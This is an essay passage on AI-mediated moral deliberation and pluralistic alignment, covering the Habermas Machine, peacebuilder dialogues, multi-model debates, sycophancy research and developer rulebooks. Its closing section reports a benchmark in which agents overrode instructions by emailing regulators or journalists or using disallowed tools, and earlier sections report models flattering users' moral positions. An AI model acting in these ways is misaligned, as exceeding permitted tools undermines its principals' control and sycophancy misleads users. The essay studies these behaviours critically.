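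To see how the statements treated minorities, the team used software to place each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight *w* in the formula

statement = *w* × minority opinion + (1 − *w*) × majority opinion.

On average, the minority made up 29% of its group. Its opinion had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinion were at +1 and the minority's at −1, the first statement would be at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. Minorities gained some influence over the wording by criticising it, but participants' own opinions moved towards the majority's more often than towards the minority's.

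The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. The participants discussed nine issues in three one-hour sessions, without the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The team found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. However, the system cannot check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up with a well-written statement of it.

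### Later studies and uses

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Later studies have mostly tested other ways of bringing a model into a discussion, with mixed results.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money between charities, with or without a language model facilitating live. Participants rated how heard they felt at 4.5 on average without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of the two kinds tested, and they were equally satisfied. The task was friendly, so a facilitator may have had little to improve.

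A model's effect on disagreement can depend on its instructions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, 2025) describes an experiment in which 711 people discussed political controversies and could move between groups. Those who received suggested messages based on their own opinions remained about as segregated by opinion as before. Others received suggestions that took account of the other members' perspectives, and their groups became more mixed. Simply instructing people to consider those perspectives had no detectable effect on segregation. Talking one-to-one with a model may not help much either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports no evidence that such conversations narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although deliberative polls had narrowed it.

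Unequal power is a harder problem. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one less powerful "junior" who disagreed with them. When a model posted its own arguments against the majority, the juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. When it also passed on the junior's views in its own words, juniors contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages they thought came from a machine. The group's decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases, whatever the model did. The Habermas Machine hides who holds which opinion, which may protect junior members, but its experiments did not involve people who had power over each other.

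In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe a test of a related method in a much more serious conflict. It involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues, and then all three groups held a joint one. In each dialogue, participants wrote answers to questions and voted on a sample of other people's answers, and software estimated the votes they had not cast.

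The organisers looked for answers that did well in every group. One of their measures was

score(*s*) = the lowest percentage of any group that agrees with statement *s*.

A statement's score is its lowest level of support in any group, so a large group cannot outvote a small one. For example, a statement with 95%, 95% and 40% support in three groups scores 40, while one with 84% support in all three scores 84. A language model condensed the best answers into a few statements. Native speakers compared these with the originals, and representatives of every side reviewed them. All the participants then voted on the statements, and no AI was involved in the count.

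The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. All three groups ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. This agreement is impressive given the circumstances, but the participants were all peacebuilders, so the project cannot show whether the method would work with people who reject peacebuilding. Konya and colleagues present it as a case study rather than a controlled test, and it cannot show how much the model contributed.

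### Policy opinions or value frameworks

Most of the evidence on the Habermas Machine concerns policy opinions. People's written opinions usually included reasons, so a group statement could mention several values. But the measure of how group statements treated minorities placed everything on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so a statement could be placed correctly and still misdescribe why the minority disagreed. Participants often reported learning about other people's views, but nobody asked them to state an opponent's reasons in a way the opponent would accept. The experiments therefore don't show whether the system helps people understand an unfamiliar value framework.

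A language model may help people avoid the question that divides them. Suppose a model reads what a doctor and a family have written about a man on a ventilator, and drafts the sentence "We all want to respect his dignity." Everyone endorses it. The doctor takes it to mean that the man should not have to go on suffering, while the family takes it to mean that nobody should abandon him. They have agreed on an abstraction, as the constitution-writers Sunstein describes do, but they may not realise how much it leaves open.

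A system that searches for statements people will endorse may tend to produce sentences like this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that, with large groups, such a system might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Tessler's small groups, however, received informative statements.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a baseline in which a language model rates group statements on a scale from 1 (extremely clear) to 7 (extremely ambiguous). A statement scores 4 if it balances several views and so leaves the overall position unclear. This makes the scale awkward to use for moral conflicts, because a careful statement of two opposed positions might get the same score as an evasive one.

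The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues show both the danger and a remedy. The organisers listed "equality" as a value that all three groups shared. The statement from the Israeli Jews referred to equal rights regardless of origin or nationality, while the one from the Palestinian citizens of Israel called for "justice, equality and liberation for all". Konya and colleagues state that listing the statements together does not make them equivalent.

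People solved this problem by talking. The Israeli Jewish participants had said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 would cross a red line. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed this, some worried that it would rule out explaining why the attack had happened. They worked out that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, whereas "explanation" meant describing its causes. Only justification was forbidden, and the distinction proved useful in later discussions. A model could encourage such conversations by asking each member what a draft would require in a particular case. If the doctor and the family had to say whether respecting the patient's dignity meant leaving the ventilator on until Friday, they would soon discover their disagreement.

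### When choosing the wording becomes arbitration

The Habermas Machine resembles a mediator in that the members rank the statements and nobody has to act on the winner. But it also uses a reward model's predictions to choose which drafts the members see, and they never read most of them. These predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves poorly. They could also be less accurate for someone with an unfamiliar moral vocabulary, who would not know if the system had discarded the statement she would have liked best.

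The rule for combining preferences also favours some people over others. Suppose five members would rate statement X at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and statement Y at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. X has the higher average, 5.8 against 4.8, but Y is better for the least satisfied member. Researchers tried both standards in an earlier version of the system. Both require comparing the strength of different people's preferences on a common scale. The Habermas Machine avoids this by using only rankings, but it would still choose X because four of the five members prefer it. The three-group measure used in the peacebuilders' dialogues protects a minority better, if the organisers have recognised it as a group.

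Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the design as a whole. Participants write opinions and rate statements alone, so they never have to defend a view to anyone who disagrees. A model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. The process also cannot end with the finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers misread Habermas, who required people to be open to agreement but did not think discussion had to produce it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar criticism to Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking.

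The point about questions applies mainly to the experiments, since a town could choose its own questions, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges. The point about irreconcilable positions is stronger. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". This is possible, but a system that selects the statements people most approve of may leave the disagreement out.

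Choosing the wording amounts to arbitration when the words bind people who had no real chance to reject them. If a council adopts the winning statement as policy, the software has done much to determine the outcome, as a chair can by choosing the order of votes. The members keep more control if they can write their own drafts, vote for "none of these" and attach a dissent. The essay on the Habermas Machine also suggests showing people the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. Someone has to enforce such safeguards, and Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that democratic institutions currently have the capacity to govern these tools.

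People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical about AI. A group containing only people who trust AI could find common ground more easily but represent the public less well.

### Models that debate moral cases

Some researchers have had models debate each other without human participants. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged who was at fault and explained their verdicts. If they disagreed, they could continue for up to four rounds.

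In one format, two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of cases against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of cases.

In the other format, the models answered in turn, and GPT-4.1 became the most likely to conform. It immediately gave the same verdict as Claude in nearly 90% of cases when Claude answered first, while Claude immediately matched GPT-4.1 in only about 40% when the order was reversed.

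Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate this conformity from each system's usual preferences. The odds of GPT-4.1 choosing a verdict were 9.2 times higher if one other model had already chosen it in the same round, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 70%. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude. With all three models taking part, when GPT-4.1 answered first and Claude last, GPT-4.1 steered over 70% of cases to the verdict that the writer was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude answered second.

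The researchers also examined whether the models came to cite the same values. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The similarity of two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two explanations have five values each and share three, their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

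In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the average similarity of the models' stated values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% in debates that never reached consensus. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty when they changed their verdicts. This is evidence that verdicts and stated values converge, but it does not show that the values caused the agreement, since a model that has changed its verdict may then state values that fit the new one. The value labels are also rough, as a human judge's labels had a similarity of only 0.53 with the model's.

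Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, and they note that newer models had already replaced the ones they tested, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. Their more lasting finding is that changing the speaking order, which is morally irrelevant, can change a moral verdict.

Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, reports a much smaller study of six dialogues and 72 messages. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns defending or criticising Cox's own proposal for AI alignment, which treats alignment as building relationships rather than control. The models raised different objections. Claude, for instance, asked how anyone could tell real moral development from an imitation, while Gemini asked about bias. Cox concludes that the dialogues deepened and produced new ideas.

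The evidence for this is weak. Messages in the middle of the dialogues were 42% longer than those at the start, which was taken as a sign of depth, but longer messages need not contain better arguments. The instructions told the models to look for common ground in the last turn. Claude took part in four of the six dialogues and assessed all six. Cox checked its assessments against those of other copies of Claude, which could share its biases. The study is more useful as a way to collect objections to a proposal than as evidence that models can resolve moral disagreements.

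### Why agreement between models is not agreement between people

Several models may agree about a moral case because they learned from similar text or because one copied another's answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgements of real dilemmas with people's. Where people disagreed strongly, the models did not reflect the variety of human judgements and relied on a narrower range of values. A consensus among such models could leave out the framework that makes a dispute difficult.

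Better models might correct this, but an agreement between two models would still not commit the family or the doctor to anything. An agreement between people gives each of them a reason to keep it, because they accepted it and others are relying on them. The family's agreement to review the decision on Friday matters because the doctor can hold them to it.

The same problem arises when a model speaks for a particular person. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since participants must keep reading, writing and returning to the discussion even with an efficient mediator. This could help people find promising proposals among thousands. But suppose the daughter's representative accepts turning off the ventilator because it correctly predicts that she would change her mind after talking to the nurse. She has not had that conversation, and she may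 still believe that turning it off means abandoning her father. She has not agreed until she hears the reasons and accepts them herself.

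## How an AI assistant should answer users with conflicting frameworks

People also bring moral disagreements to the AI assistants they use for everyday tasks. Suppose Elena and Marco share an assistant to manage their father's affairs. He is 82, lives alone on the third floor and has fallen twice this winter. Elena believes children should take in a parent who needs care, so she wants him to move into her spare room. Marco thinks their father should live as he chooses, and would like him to stay in his flat with a daily visitor and an alarm. Their father says he would rather stay but doesn't want to be a burden. Elena and Marco ask the assistant what they should do.

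Elena and Marco have no common scale for weighing a daughter's duty against a father's independence. They may also lack some shared vocabulary. Marco calls both plans "care options", but to Elena, paying a stranger to look after her father would be a way of failing to care for him.

### Four possible designs

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of sample answers, which tends to favour answers that suit the average rater. Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three designs.

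- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model adopts a perspective that the user specifies, and gives an answer that follows from it.
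- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In symbols, P_M(*y* | *x*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*), where P_M and P_H are the probabilities that the model and a person from that population give answer *y* to question *x*.

Mediators suggest a further design, in which the assistant asks questions and helps the siblings talk to each other.

| Design | What Elena and Marco would hear |
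|---|---|
| Range of views | Some families think a child should take the parent in, some think he should live as he likes, and some put his safety first. Here is the case for each. |
| Requested view | If Elena asks for an answer based on filial duty, he should move in with her. If Marco asks for one based on independence, he should stay. |
| Population match | If 55% of the chosen population would move him in, the model recommends this in 55% of conversations. |
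| Facilitation | What would each of you be failing to do if the other plan went ahead? What does your father mean by "a burden"? |

A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so each needs its own evidence. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works in or near the field. Of these, 29 stated both what the model should do with disagreement and whose views it should reflect. Only four of the 29 tested whether a model covers a range of views, and all four used a whole population instead of comparing countries or social groups.

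### Presenting the range of views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models cover a range of views. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions on politics and personal values. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of the questions, rated how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on other participants' opinions. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5. A model's score on a question is

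coverage = number of views covered ÷ number of views found.

On gun control, for example, participants held six views. An answer that reflected only the most popular view (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed view (about 5%) would score 0.33, because it covered two of the six. If each view counted in proportion to its supporters, the same answer would score about 0.66.

The models averaged 0.39 out of 1. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models represented it would raise the score only to 0.69. On the version weighted by popularity, an answer that satisfied just the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score differently. The method is promising because people who hold a view judge whether they recognise it in the answer. But a survey of English-speaking Americans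 might include few people who think about parents as Elena does.

Users who tell an assistant what they believe can get a narrower answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the points people made in real online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer views once they knew the user's own. Elena would therefore probably get a less complete list after explaining how she feels, which is when she most needs the other views. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models also overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains, so a long list may include the same view twice.

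Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable. If the father's doctor has found that the father can no longer manage the stairs, the assistant would mislead the siblings by presenting this as one opinion among several. Even a perfect list of reasonable views may not help them much, because they already know they disagree. The list helps most if it includes an option neither has considered, such as a ground-floor flat near Elena's house.

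### Adopting the view a user asks for

Marco could use a steerable assistant to understand his sister. If he asks it to explain filial duty as people who believe in it see it, he may learn that she is not accusing him of meanness. But if each sibling privately asks only for their own view, the assistant may just argue each one's side.

Models tend to side with the user even when nobody asks them to, which researchers call sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 42% of cases, the models affirmed behaviour that human judges had found inappropriate. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes "moral sycophancy" as affirming whichever side of a moral conflict the user is on. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures this with 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair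 describing one conflict from both parties' sides, by counting how often a model tells both parties that they are not at fault.

That test suits conflicts in which somebody behaved badly. Elena and Marco may both be blameless, and an assistant can consistently tell each of them so. It would be inconsistent if it told Elena that their father should move and told Marco that their father should stay, without telling either that it had argued only from the view they held. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines "perspective sycophancy" as excessive mirroring of a user's worldview, but acknowledges that what counts as excessive depends on one's own norms. It is reasonable to require a shared assistant to label an answer that comes from one perspective and to offer the other sibling the same service.

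A model may also reach the expected recommendation for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models apply the policies of different organisations. In one domain, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though some models followed the prescribed reasoning much more closely than others. Similarly, an assistant asked to reason from filial duty might tell Elena to take her father in because this is cheaper. She would not notice the wrong reasoning until the costs changed. Sorensen and colleagues add that a broad label such as "traditional" can lead a model to produce a stereotype.

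### Matching a population

A distributionally pluralistic model is useful for piloting a survey, but it is an odd source of advice, because Elena and Marco could each ask it the same question and get opposite recommendations by chance. Telling them what share of people hold each view would be more helpful, though a view's popularity doesn't show that it is right for their father.

The choice of population matters too. The users' city, country and church may each give a different answer, and matching a population's overall opinion can hide errors about groups within it. Suppose half of a population is over 60. If 80% of the older half and 20% of the younger half would move the father in, the overall figure is 50%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures also gets 50% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar hypothetical case to explain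 why developers should say whose views they are trying to match.

The usual training to follow instructions and suit human raters seems to make models less representative in this sense. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ. On questions from international opinion surveys, the distance between US respondents and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The other models tested on these questions also moved further from the human answers, though sometimes only slightly. These are old models, and a narrower spread of answers is not always a fault, since a good adviser's answers should not vary at random.

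### Asking questions and helping the siblings talk

An assistant can ask questions that bring out facts the siblings have overlooked. Elena might say that letting her father stay in his flat would mean leaving him to strangers, while Marco might say that moving him would mean treating him like a child. When the assistant asks what their father means by "a burden", they may realise that neither of them has asked him. They could then invite him into the conversation, or suggest that he spend a month with Elena before anyone gives notice on the flat.

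The Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group to rank, but a family's assistant would have to follow a live conversation and decide when to speak. Researchers have only begun to test this. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) sets up text discussions between three people and a model that can step in without being asked. *ProMediate* (2025) simulated negotiations with several parties and issues, and found that socially skilled AI mediators could improve the course of the discussion but did not reliably increase agreement. *ProMediConv* (2026) tested models on 972 Chinese legal disputes and reports persistent limitations in their mediation. It covers only text and one legal system, and legal disputes differ greatly from conversations between siblings.

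Developers mostly train models to help one user with one goal, so serving two people at once creates new problems. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a shared assistant needs an explicit rule for conflicts, because without one it may favour assertive wording or whoever speaks most often. If Marco writes long, confident messages and Elena writes short, hesitant ones, he may get his way for that reason alone. The assistant may also know more than either of them. If Elena has told it privately that she is exhausted and half hopes Marco will win, it should not tell Marco, but it could ask both siblings how much care they can realistically provide.

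Starting with questions seems best for this family, since the decision is theirs and they have some time. Elena and Marco may still want information or a draft argument, and an assistant that answered every request with a question would soon become tiresome. Its questions can also steer them. For example, "How can we keep him safe?" makes falls the central issue before either sibling has agreed that they are.

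### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on every side of moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words, and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive issues. It should be able to make the strongest case for a view in terms that people who hold it would recognise. The constitution also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. When several people use Claude together, the constitution allows for different users to have authority over different matters, as in an organisation.

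OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. The 2025 versions direct its models to describe significant views fairly, give each one attention in proportion to its support, and say so when the evidence strongly favours one. On most moral questions, a model should give relevant context without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that atrocities such as genocide and slavery are wrong.

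An assistant following either document would probably set out the case for each of the siblings' plans and leave the choice to the family, but the answers could still differ. If the assistant gives each view attention in proportion to its support, Elena's may get only a sentence in a country where few people share it. This approach resembles the popularity-weighted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' score. If the assistant instead has to state Elena's view as she would, it needs as much space as the view requires.

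### Testing for even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A language model graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful, and also checked for refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a test of about 500 questions, some neutral and others with a strong political slant. OpenAI checked the answers for several kinds of bias, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias.

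Both companies designed their own tests and used models as graders, so outside checks are valuable. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored the values they expressed from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that this was not clearly different from zero. A model can lean one way on this test and still score well on Anthropic's, because it can write equally good essays for both sides but favor one when it has to choose.

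Neutrality is also different from coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of how politically slanted people found the same models' answers. The models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a vague, centrist answer seems neutral because it offends nobody, even though it may not represent anyone's view.

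None of these political tests fits Elena and Marco very well, because the conflict between filial duty and personal independence isn't one between left and right. A better test would be to have the assistant explain each sibling's view to the other, and have the siblings grade the explanations. Developers should then repeat it with other families, including some from traditions they don't know well.

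### Who chose the rules

The companies wrote these rules, but they have also tried asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution and trained a small model on it, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own, but the public's emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and showed less social bias on a standard test. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested whether the method makes a model represent more viewpoints.

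People may endorse the same slogan for different reasons when they vote on principles. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute tried to avoid this in 2024 with a "moral graph". A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how a model should respond to three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked each person what they would pay attention to in such a choice and wrote a short description of the value behind their answer. Other participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. Each "yes" adds an arrow from the old value to the new one, and values with many arrows pointing to them count as wiser for that kind of situation.

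The method resembles Taylor's arguments from transitions because participants judge a move between two values without placing both on an outside scale. But Taylor has in mind people who correct their own errors, whereas the participants judged imagined changes in stories written by a language model. Nearly nine in ten participants said the process represented them well, but a majority might regard moving from filial duty to independence as simply growing up, in which case the graph would record their prejudice as a gain in wisdom.

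These experiments have had a modest effect on the products. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from the public exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Its staff wrote the 2026 constitution, with comments from outside experts. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge sample answers, compared their judgements with the Model Spec, and changed some passages. In each case the company decided which suggestions to adopt.

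### Whether fixed rules can settle plural values

A better process for writing rules may not be enough. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed statement of values can keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent, for three reasons that reinforce each other.

1. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Elena may offer her spare room out of love, guilt or fear of gossip, and the record of her choice looks the same.
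2. Basic values have no common measure, so no single formula can rank every outcome correctly.
3. Widely used systems change the world for which their designers wrote the rules. For example, "consent" may need a new meaning once people agree to things because they have come to trust an assistant that gains from being trusted.

Spizzirri accepts that a system can keep several values in view without ranking them. But when it has to act, it must apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which he thinks would not work on a large scale. Written principles have the same problem, because telling a model to be both helpful and harmless doesn't tell it what to do when it cannot be both.

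Spizzirri's list of ways to act seems too pessimistic. Amartya Sen argues that it is reasonable to choose any option that no other option beats. Asking a person each time is impractical for millions of small tasks, but it is right for deciding where a father should live. Spizzirri also says that asking people brings back the gap between facts and values. It would if the assistant treated their answer as evidence of what is best, but the assistant can instead accept that the decision is theirs.

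He also accepts that fixed rules often suit bounded tools under supervision, and that the trap arises only when rules stop changing in response to what happens. Many researchers already think this way. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Anthropic and OpenAI both revise their documents, but a revision every few months does not help Elena if nobody at the company learns that its model misdescribes her.

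### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trouble lies in how developers represent values. A list of preferences records that Elena ranks her spare room above the flat and that Marco ranks them the other way round, but not why, so a moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Preferences also mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Documents like Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec contain reasons, but they leave the model to interpret words such as "fair" in each new case.

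Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a name drawn from the distinction between thick and thin concepts. Such a model would represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values. For Elena, it might record that caring for a parent involves being there at meals, noticing when he is low, and repaying what he once did for her. An assistant could use that to suggest plans it could not find from a ranking. If being there matters most, for instance, it might suggest that Elena spend every evening at the flat.

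The proposal fits much of what philosophers have found about understanding other frameworks, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still mostly theoretical. The hardest part may be separating real values from social pressure. A designer who distrusts tradition could easily classify filial duty as pressure, and one who distrusts individualism could do the same with Marco's wish for independence. The model would then be biased toward one side before anyone asked it a question. Edelman and colleagues want people to be able to reflect on such classifications and endorse them, which would help if Elena can see and correct the classification.

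### Reasoning about what people would agree to

Contractualists look for norms that people with different values could all accept. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an assistant should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should have a say in those standards. The psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues add that real negotiation is too slow for most decisions. They suggest that an AI system could estimate what the parties would agree to, using rules of thumb for ordinary cases and more careful reasoning for unusual or important ones.

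This works quite well for the assistant's own conduct. Elena and Marco could both accept that it should keep each sibling's private messages confidential, help both of them equally, and not cancel the lease without their father's consent. Elena might accept the last rule because a daughter should honour her father, and Marco because the flat is his father's home. Gerald Gaus would call this convergence, because they accept the same rule for different reasons.

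Predicting what people would agree to works less well for the question the siblings asked. Reasonable people might agree to either plan, and the prediction will depend on who the system assumes is taking part and what it assumes they care about. The siblings can also reject the prediction, because they have not agreed to anything. A prediction is most useful as a proposal, or in an emergency when nobody can answer.

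### Whether models are competent enough

All these proposals assume that a model will apply its rules consistently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models on three invented dilemmas in which an AI agent either takes a certain action or doesn't. In one, a customer support agent has instructions to recommend upgrades to people whose plan does not suit them, and a confused elderly customer has already declined an upgrade because of the cost.

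The researchers worded each dilemma five ways without changing the facts, and raised the stakes in five steps. In further versions, everyone involved wanted the same outcome and the rules allowed it. They ran each model 10,500 times in all and measured four things without deciding which choice was right.

- Stability (*S*): the model should act in the same way however the dilemma is worded.
- Monotonicity (*M*): as the stakes rise, its rate of acting may change in one direction but should not go back and forth.
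- Decisiveness (*D*): it should not choose as if by tossing a coin. If it acts with probability *p*, then *D* = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 at *p* = 0.5, 0.64 at *p* = 0.9 and 1 at *p* = 1. The reported figure is an average over the five levels of stakes.
- Pareto viability (*P*): it should choose the option that everyone prefers and the rules permit.

The overall score is the fourth root of *S* × *M* × *D* × *P*, so a model that completely fails one test scores zero. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Success in one dilemma did not carry over to others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 0.99 on a chemical leak and 0.21 on a question about data privacy. Most troubling, rewording alone changed one model's rate of acting by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. If the same is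 true of family matters, the assistant's advice might depend on whether Elena or Marco typed the question.

Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three scripted dilemmas, and they acknowledge that the sample is small. An assistant can also be consistent without having good judgement. In the privacy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the customer the details and Kimi usually withheld them, yet both scored about 0.8. The decisiveness test is also debatable, because choosing at random between two plans that are on a par could be fair, as in a lottery, though the assistant should tell the siblings that it is doing so.

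An assistant could pass these tests without settling moral questions, because Libert and colleagues count an assistant as decisive if it consistently waits for a human. Their results therefore support a modest role for current models, but are a much more serious problem for proposals in which a model estimates agreements or applies principles without anyone checking.

### When the assistant has to act

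If the assistant can make bookings and send messages, presenting both sides is not enough. Suppose Marco tells it to hire a daily visitor for their father, and Elena tells it to give notice on the flat. Refusing both requests would not be neutral, because their father would stay where he is, which is closer to what Marco wants.

One way to choose is to combine the siblings' ratings of each plan. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas in which a setting, α, controls how much weight the less satisfied person gets. The result is the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, which for two people is the square root of the product of their ratings. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lower rating.

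| Plan | Elena | Marco | α = 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in with Elena | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Stay, with Elena there each evening | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first plan wins if α is below 1, the second wins if it is above 1, and they tie at 1, so whoever sets α decides where the father will live. Sorensen and colleagues note that the method assumes that values are commensurable and that ratings mean the same thing to different people, and the siblings may reject both assumptions. They would do better to agree in advance on a closure rule, and to let the assistant act alone only when either of them can easily undo the result. For example, it could book a visitor for one week, but it should not end the lease unless their father and both siblings agree.

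An assistant's instructions can also conflict with the values its developer has trained into it. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) studied this with 128 invented sets of company documents from 16 fields. Half of the sets revealed serious wrongdoing, such as the sale of expired medicines, and half were innocent. The agent's task was to summarise the documents and write an internal log, but it could also send emails, export files and delete reports. The study tested 12 mostly small models and counted an override whenever an agent contacted outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, or used a tool that its task did not allow.

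GPT-5-mini overrode its instructions in 0.3% of runs, while the four open models with ordinary safety training did so in 43% to 48%. When the documents revealed wrongdoing, Google's Gemma-3-12B, one of the four open models, contacted outsiders in 43% of runs. After programmers removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests, it did so in only 7%. The same change made almost no difference to how often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B contacted outsiders, so safety training does not explain all such behaviour.

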